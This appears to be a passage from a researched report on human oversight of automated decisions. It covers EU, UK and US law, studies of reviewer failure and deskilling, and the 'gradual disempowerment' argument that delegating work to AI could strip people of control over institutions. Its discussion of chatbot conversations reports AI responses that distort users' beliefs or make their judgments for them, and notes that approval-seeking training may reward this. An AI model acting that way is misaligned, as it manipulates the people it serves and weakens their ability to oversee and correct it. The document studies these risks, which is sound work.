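Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The change took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

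| High-risk system | When the oversight rules apply |
|---|---|
| Used for purposes such as hiring, credit or benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Already in use, and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

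The exemption for older systems gives companies a reason to install systems before the deadline and then avoid major improvements. A bank could keep an old credit model outside the rules indefinitely by not changing its design. The same regulation weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and organisations now only have to take measures that support staff in learning about it.

Article 14 may not apply to simple programs, because the AI Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. A European version of Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act. Article 22 could still apply, because it covers automated processing of personal data whether or not the software counts as AI.

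### Britain and the United States

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

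The British law also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. People in Britain therefore have less power to prevent an automated decision, but firmer grounds for arguing that a decision was still automated if a person approved it without properly reviewing it.

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-25-21, on federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, monitor them and train the staff who operate them. People harmed by a decision should get timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply or stop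 using the system, but their chief AI officers can waive requirements. A new administration can also replace the memo without Congress, just as the administration that issued it replaced the previous administration's memo.

Several states have passed laws on AI in health insurance. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or other qualified health professional to make any decision to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas bars companies that review treatment for insurers from using an automated system to make all or part of a decision to refuse. Since mid-2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgment. State insurance laws generally do not apply to Medicare or to health plans that employers fund themselves, and many patients therefore get no protection from these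 laws.

A doctor can also sign a decision after almost no review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine treatment and did not deny anyone care, because patients had already had the treatment. Reviewing 300,000 requests takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. An insurer therefore has a strong financial reason to keep reviews short unless the law makes it show what the doctor examined.

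### How a rejected job applicant could lose

Suppose a bank receives 600 applications for a job (the figures are invented) and uses the kind of system described in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). Software extracts information from each CV, compares it with the job description, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, from which a recruiter chooses. The shortlist has 30 names. Maria is well qualified, but the software extracts her work history incorrectly and ranks her 212th.

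Maria first has to find out that software scored her. If she then complains under Article 22, the bank may reply that a recruiter made the decision. The recruiter did choose among the 30 people on the shortlist, but never opened Maria's file. The SCHUFA ruling should help her, because the bank relied on the score to drop everyone below 30th place. The bank has a better defence if the recruiter skimmed the full list. Only the bank has the records that would show how carefully the recruiter looked.

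Even if Maria wins that argument, the bank may claim an exception, for instance that it had too many applicants to hire anyone without automated screening. She would then be entitled to human intervention, but the reviewer might rely on the same misread history, and someone else might already have the job. In Britain the bank would not need one of the EU's exceptions, so the dispute would start with whether it had offered her a proper review.

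Article 14 would apply from December 2027 if the bank's system was new or had changed significantly. It would require that the recruiter be able to disregard the scores, but the recruiter could do so only for applicants whose files they opened. If the software had wrongly excluded 3% of the 570 people left off the shortlist, or about 17 people, careful review of the 30 shortlisted applicants would not help those 17. Reading 50 of the rejected CVs at random would give the recruiter nearly an 80% chance of finding at least one of them.

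The recruiter may also know too little about the software to judge its scores. Punzi and colleagues point out that a supplier must make its recruitment system comply even if it runs on another company's language model. If that company does not disclose enough about the model, the supplier cannot fully explain its weaknesses to the bank. Maria could ask the bank to explain the system's role in its decision or complain to a regulator, but Article 14 itself gives her no right to have a person decide her application.

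### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorted them by their main approach and found problems with each approach.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
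|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token human is enough to avoid the rule |
| Stress the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm | 14 | People often override algorithms for the worse |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines it precisely, and its usual elements are ineffective or hard to achieve |

The usual elements of human review are the authority to disagree with the algorithm, an understanding of how it works, and attention to all the relevant information. Green argues that officials often already have this authority but use it badly, that explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and that algorithms change how people weigh the other information.

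Green also argues that these policies legitimise flawed tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score cannot improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences, and that if the court doubted the score's accuracy or fairness, it should have kept the score from judges until those problems were fixed.

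Human oversight can also shift blame from those who supply or choose a tool to those who review its results. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Such software might still produce useful leads, but only if officers reject the 24 false matches in every 25, so the department's leaders had chosen a tool that was safe only with near-perfect review.

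Green gives strong evidence that people often review badly, but not that they always do. Green cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Michigan's fraud accusations were also wrong less often when employees had some part in them.

A review of more than 100 studies, which Wilson and colleagues cite, found that people and AI together performed worse on average than whichever was better alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the person and improved it where the AI was not. This suggests assigning reviewers to decisions where they have knowledge the AI lacks. The review does not show that AI makes people worse, because a combination can perform worse than the better of the two and still outperform the weaker one.

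The claim about legitimacy has less direct support. Green compared the text of policies with research on human behaviour, but did not compare places with and without such policies. A direct test would examine whether agencies adopt less accurate systems after a law allows them on condition that a human reviews the output.

Green's alternative, institutional oversight, would start by banning some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, the human role would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that follow clear rules. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs discretion, people would decide alone. In mixed cases, people would decide without the algorithm unless tests showed that it improved their decisions.

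The agency would run those tests first on laypeople and then on the officials who would use the system. It would also need public approval. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's consent before using surveillance technology. Requiring approval would make leaders answer for adopting a system, but it would not guarantee that the system is good. Australian ministers, for example, wanted the savings that Robodebt promised. Publishing the lawyers' advice against it would probably have done more good than another political vote.

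### The Supervisor's twelve assumptions

The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, reached a similar conclusion by listing twelve mistaken assumptions about automated systems and the people who oversee them, and illustrating each with a case or study.

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in expected conditions | A Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
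| It will hand unusual cases to a person | A symptom checker used in Britain's health service missed serious conditions |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | Radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms |
| Human supervision means the decision is not automated | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a reoffending score |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | Ofqual's advisory group could not change its grading algorithm |
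| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a faulty control system |
| Overseers have adequate means to override | Polish employment advisers lacked time, training and clear guidance |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose treatments less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
| Oversight makes up for a defective system | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM Watson's cancer advice |
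| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in a domestic-violence risk tool |
| Overseers are able to do the task | The safety driver in Uber's fatal crash was watching a television show |
| Overseers have the right intentions | Robodebt staff worked under targets for the number of debt notices |

The examples show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. Some of the failures also had other causes. Robodebt's targets discouraged careful review, but the scheme would have been unlawful even if its staff had meant well.

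The EDPS also recommends explainable systems, although it lists trusting explanations as a mistake. Both positions can be right, because an explanation helps a reviewer more when it points to evidence the reviewer can check than when it only sounds convincing.

The EDPS would presume that a process is automated where staff rely heavily on recommendations, and would expect the organisation to oversee it effectively. The SCHUFA ruling takes a similar approach. Legislators could go further and make the organisation prove that its staff exercise independent judgment, which would help applicants like Maria, who cannot see the bank's records.

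### Better review and proof that it works

Better design can improve human review. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends giving reviewers enough time, showing them examples of system failures during training and, where time allows, having them decide before they see the system's answer. The evidence for deciding first comes mainly from experiments, and some studies have found that seeing failures during training reduces automation bias.

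The EDPS also suggests a second reviewer, although pairs of students did no better than individuals in Skitka's simulator. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and work independently, 16% of errors get past both, but 40% get through if the second approves whatever the first approved. An agency should therefore hide the first reviewer's decision from the second and investigate whenever they disagree.

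Airports already test baggage screeners with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they caught each one. A benefits agency could test its reviewers in a similar way by planting wrong recommendations among real ones and removing them before they affected anyone. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the agency could be about 95% confident that they would catch between 50% and 70% of similar errors. With only 20 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would be roughly 40% to 80%.

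Planted errors would measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, which is what agencies most need to know, but they have to resemble real errors. Adding a knife to a baggage X-ray is easier than inventing a believable benefits file with a subtle mistake in the income history. Reviewers who learned to recognise the fakes might be careful only with those. Frequent tests could also make reviewers more alert. That is useful if the tests continue, but a brief trial would overstate how well people review when they aren't being tested.

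Logging overrides is cheaper and can reveal patterns, such as officials overriding a score more often for one racial group. Logs are less useful for judging whether review works. European guidance treats very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that the decision is really automated. But a careful reviewer would also nearly always agree with an accurate system, and pressure to disagree more often would make that reviewer's decisions less accurate.

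Allegheny County has required staff to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This produces a useful record but makes agreeing with the system easier than overriding it. An agency could reduce the imbalance by also requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements.

Green and the EDPS both want agencies to justify a system before they deploy it. The EDPS draws on the legal scholar Johann Laux, who proposes building distrust into institutions by rotating overseers, publishing tests of their performance and letting people challenge decisions in court. Laux accepts that this would not remove all risk.

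The Dane County trial shows that a government can test a tool and its users together, but the county adopted the tool before it had the results. A useful requirement would set a deadline for results and specify in advance what would make the agency stop using the tool. Testing would also need to cover more than the first few weeks, because a tool's effect can fade, as it did in Travis County.

None of this shows how much a legal duty to have human review reduces harm. The EU's postponement gives researchers a chance to study this by planting the same kinds of error in hiring or lending systems before and after December 2027, and comparing systems that the rules cover with older ones that remain exempt. The comparison would be imperfect because companies can choose whether to redesign an old system, but it would show whether reviewers catch more mistakes once the law requires effective oversight.

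## Whether many acts of delegation add up to a loss of control

Laws on human review deal with one decision or one system at a time. An agency could obey all of them and still find, after twenty years of sensible purchases, that none of its staff could do the work without the software. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something similar could happen to whole societies, and that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments even if no AI system ever disobeyed anyone or tried to seize power.

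### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why today's institutions serve people fairly well. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Companies also need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, but it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. They note that payments for labour have made up about 60% of national output in the United States for over a century.

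AI could become the competitive choice for most of this work. A company that waits for a person to approve each order may lose customers to a rival that lets software decide. Governments face similar pressure from rival states and tight budgets. In culture, AI can supply songs, news and companionship cheaply and tailor them to each person. The shift to AI may also come early because people expect it. If students think software will replace accountants, fewer will train as accountants, and employers will have to buy the software.

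Once institutions need people less, they have less reason to treat people well. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which can become less responsive to citizens because they do not depend on citizens' taxes. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies could become less responsive for the same reason. It would also need fewer soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, people might be unable to understand or contest them without using more AI.

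Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. For example, people who have lost their wages might vote for a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies. That may be the best policy available, but it would leave citizens dependent on the government for their income when the government no longer needs their taxes. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to protect their position.

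In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In the severe outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving people struggling to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### Human deliberation as a bottleneck

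In the most extreme scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe for governments, officials come to see human decision-making as an inefficiency or a security risk. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, treats this attitude as central to the process. Suppose software proposes a decision in a minute and a person takes two days to review it. A manager whose job depends on waiting times will see that human review causes nearly all the delay and will cut it back. The remaining reviewers then get less practice and miss more errors, which makes human review look like even worse value at the next budget round.

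Sahoo adds that agencies keep moving money and experts to visible crises. Analysts who might have spotted a slow-building problem are reassigned or leave, and any later effort to rebuild their expertise has to compete for funding with systems that already work faster.

In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a register for contesting decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from data on real agencies, so they are not a forecast. Real institutions sometimes treat deliberation as something to minimize. The US Department of Transportation reportedly wanted draft rules in 30 days, and doctors at the insurer Cigna spent about a second on each refusal. But neither case shows that people lost the ability to do the job properly.

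Sahoo would require human deliberation for some high-impact decisions even where it is slower, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it. Part of the burden would fall on people waiting for the decisions. An agency could reduce that burden by having staff decide only a random sample of cases without AI.

### Objections and replies

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening and organise against it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, since the European Union, China and the United States differ in their laws and in the relations between workers, companies and the state. Some countries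 might reverse course while others carried on.

This is a good objection to treating the scenario as a prediction, but it offers less reassurance, because Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting direct effect. Resistance also depends on leverage, which Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. Striking writers could pressure studios because the studios still needed their scripts. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues give conflict too little attention, though they briefly consider revolt and suggest that governments could use AI to predict and suppress it. If they are right about policing, resistance would work best early, while institutions still depended on the people resisting.

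Another objection is that people would own the machines. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, people could live on dividends and direct the systems. Some people might gain a dangerous amount of power over others, but humanity as a whole would not lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, still accepts one of its points about culture. Harmful ideas have so far been limited because a culture that stopped its members from being productive could not last, but that limit would disappear if AI did the work.

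Kulveit replies to such objections in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. When listeners hear that people will lose economic power, they say that the state will redistribute wealth, and if told that the state may stop responding to citizens, they say that culture and democratic institutions will prevent it. Kulveit finds each answer reasonable alone, but argues that the declining need for people weakens their economic, political and cultural protections at once. The most capable AI systems will probably belong to large companies and governments, and will serve them before ordinary citizens.

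The reply shows why nobody should count on a single protection, but not that all of them will fail together. Much depends on how securely people hold their property. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or a state payment has no other income if it stops, so courts and elections would have to be more dependable than they are now.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the argument's assumption that institutions currently respond to people well enough for errors to get corrected. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve human interests to some degree. The public inquiries show how low that degree can be, since officials kept Robodebt and Horizon going for years in institutions staffed by people. AI therefore looks less necessary for this kind of harm, but societies may also have less protection to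 lose than the argument supposes.

A reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* on the online forum LessWrong asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate disempowerment into a transfer of authority to AI, an erosion of human influence, and the loss of any realistic way to reverse the change, and they argue that each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone does not prove disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, a workable replacement for the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Researchers can already test parts of this, starting with whether people who use AI can still work without it.

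### Whether doctors lose their skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that could become cancer, such as adenomas. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648.

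If the software caused the drop, its use led doctors to find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 unassisted examinations. But the researchers did not assign the software at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that found no other direct evidence of deskilling, notes that the season, a longer trend or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the result. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

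A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

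| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Their later rate looks better than their first, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

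Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for some of their patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. Their trial was also too small to rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly five percentage points to a rise of about two.

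Other results are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though the doctors may have improved with experience over that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with the software did better on quality measures afterwards, but the study included only six doctors.

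Colonoscopy is a mild case of delegation, because the doctor still handles the camera and looks at every image. People may lose more skill, or never acquire it, when the machine does the whole task. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them. It contrasts generative AI with calculators and search engines, which take over a narrow step and leave the reasoning to the student. A legal trainee who has only edited a chatbot's memos may resemble those students more than the doctors.

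Losing a skill does not always matter. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of navigators who can no longer steer by the stars but have GPS. A lost skill weakens human control when people need it to notice the machine's mistakes or to take over its work. The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors worked alone, which is relevant to taking over, but not how well they noticed what the software had missed.

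### Whether anyone could take the work back

The failures described in the public inquiries suggest that an automated system may be easier to replace when people still have the information or experience to make the decisions themselves. Britain could drop its exam algorithm within days partly because teachers had already predicted every student's grades. The Australian agency could check Deanna Amato's real earnings once she sued, because its staff had investigated such cases before Robodebt. In Arkansas, nurses were still visiting every patient when a court struck down the home-care formula.

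All three systems were new, so people who knew the older method were still around. They may be gone once a system has run for twenty years, and these cases don't show how many agencies plan for that loss. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate the people who oversee AI agents, train them to recognise fatigue, and set up routines that preserve their knowledge of the work. An agency could test such measures by switching the software off for one day each year and having staff decide that day's cases. If the staff stayed nearly as fast and accurate year after year, Sahoo's account of decaying capacity would be wrong about that agency. If they could barely get through the cases, the agency would still have the right to switch the system off but could hardly manage without it.

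### Handing judgment to a chatbot

People can also stop using a skill they still have. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They studied it using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the intuitive answer is wrong. In a classic example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

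The three experiments had 1,372 participants, who could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had made accurate or faulty. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accurate advice raised people's scores, and faulty advice lowered them below what people scored without AI. Consulting the assistant raised people's confidence even when it led them to a wrong answer. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted 93% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* quotes a 73% acceptance rate for faulty answers across all trials.

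AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. This matters for oversight because a reviewer who admits to not knowing can send the case to someone who does. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, and have not tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right. The effect could well be larger in offices, where people learn over months that a system is reliable.

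Sharma and colleagues looked for similar behaviour outside the laboratory, in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Another version of Claude rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the chatbot's words unchanged. Some later said of the messages "it wasn't me" and regretted sending them.

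Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, compared with under 1% of those about software. These ratings mostly concern what could happen to a user rather than what did. The researchers found signs that people had acted against their values in only 0.018% of conversations. That figure is probably too low, because few users return to tell the chatbot about their regrets.

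Users rated the worrying conversations more favourably than average. This supports the claim, made as part of the argument for gradual disempowerment, that competition can reward systems which take over people's judgment. A company that trains its chatbot to earn approval may unintentionally encourage that behaviour. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and a change in who gives feedback could explain it.

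Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They link the two papers by suggesting that, before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the human members of the winning teams mostly pass on what the AI decides, human values could lose influence while a person still signs every document. However, private chats are weak evidence about officials, who must follow rules and answer to colleagues.

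### How accuracy changes the problem

Most of today's evidence comes from systems that make frequent or obvious mistakes. Suppose an agency's software decides a million cases a year and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers catch half of the 50,000 errors, so 25,000 stand. Years later, better software gets 0.1% wrong. Reviewers now rarely see a mistake and catch 5% of the 1,000 errors, so 950 stand. These figures are invented, but the economic models predict that reviewers' effort will fall as errors become rarer.

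The better software harms far fewer people, and the agency has a much stronger case for using it. The number of wrong decisions that stand falls about 26-fold, but the number of errors that reviewers report falls 500-fold, from 25,000 to 50. Someone who counted only the reported errors would overestimate the improvement.

The remaining errors are also harder to recognise. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 cases and an unaided expert is wrong once in 100, they will disagree in about 110 of every 10,000 cases, and the expert will be wrong in about 100 of those. A sensible agency would tell its experts to defer to the software. It would need other ways to find the ten cases in which the software was wrong, such as a second, independently built system or a closer look at every disagreement.

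### Three readings of today's failures

The failures in courts and government agencies could be a warning. Lawyers filed invented cases and officials signed reports with invented sources when chatbots were plainly unreliable, so people seem unlikely to be more careful when the systems are nearly always right. As AI improves, this lack of caution becomes less worrying for single decisions, because trusting the system will more often be correct. But it becomes more worrying for whole institutions, because people who did not wait for proof that AI was accurate may not wait for proof that they can take the work back.

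Alternatively, many early users may not have known the risk and have since learned of it. Reported cases of invented citations fell during 2026, which fits that view, though better models could also explain the fall.

A more hopeful reading is that correction works as long as errors are easy to find. The judge in New Jersey, for example, withdrew his opinion a day after a lawyer complained. If this reading is right, early mistakes are worth tolerating to learn what AI can do. But when errors are hard to prove, correction can take years, as the public inquiries show, with delays of up to 16 years.

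Greater accuracy may make this kind of correction harder, because the easy errors disappear first and the remaining ones take hours of expert work to find. But AI can also make checking easier. GPT-5 found every fake case that researchers had planted in old briefs. Correction could therefore keep working if checking tools improve as fast as the systems they check and do not share their blind spots.

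The known failures may also be mostly the ones that were easy to see, and so a poor guide to the rest. Random audits of US veterans' benefits support this, because they found widespread defects that would rarely have made the news. People's mistakes go unseen too, like the defective requests for default judgment that the Los Angeles court approved. Publicity could therefore make AI look better or worse than the people it replaces. As AI improves, the visible failures will become an even poorer guide, because reviewers will catch a smaller share of the errors.

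The evidence for this bias is the strongest of the three, because it comes from random samples. But the readings could all be true. People could delegate carelessly, fix the errors that are easy to find, and never hear about the rest. Different observations would support each reading.

| Reading | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People delegate even to unreliable systems | Users who know a system's error rate still skip checks that are clearly worth their cost | Agencies expand a system only after good test results and cut back after bad ones |
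| Correction works while errors are cheap to find | Reviewers catch planted errors that take minutes to find but miss equally harmful ones that take hours | Reviewers miss the easy errors too, or catch the hard ones just as often |
| The known failures are a biased sample | Random audits find many errors of kinds that rarely lead to complaints | Audits and complaints reveal similar errors in similar proportions |

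None of these observations would show that a loss of control is permanent. Researchers would need to see a government try to withdraw a system that works well, saves money and has replaced the people who once did the job. The cases so far involve systems that courts or the public had already recognised as faulty, which makes withdrawal easier to justify. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The dilemma is especially serious here because the clearest evidence that people could not take the work back would be a failed attempt to do so.
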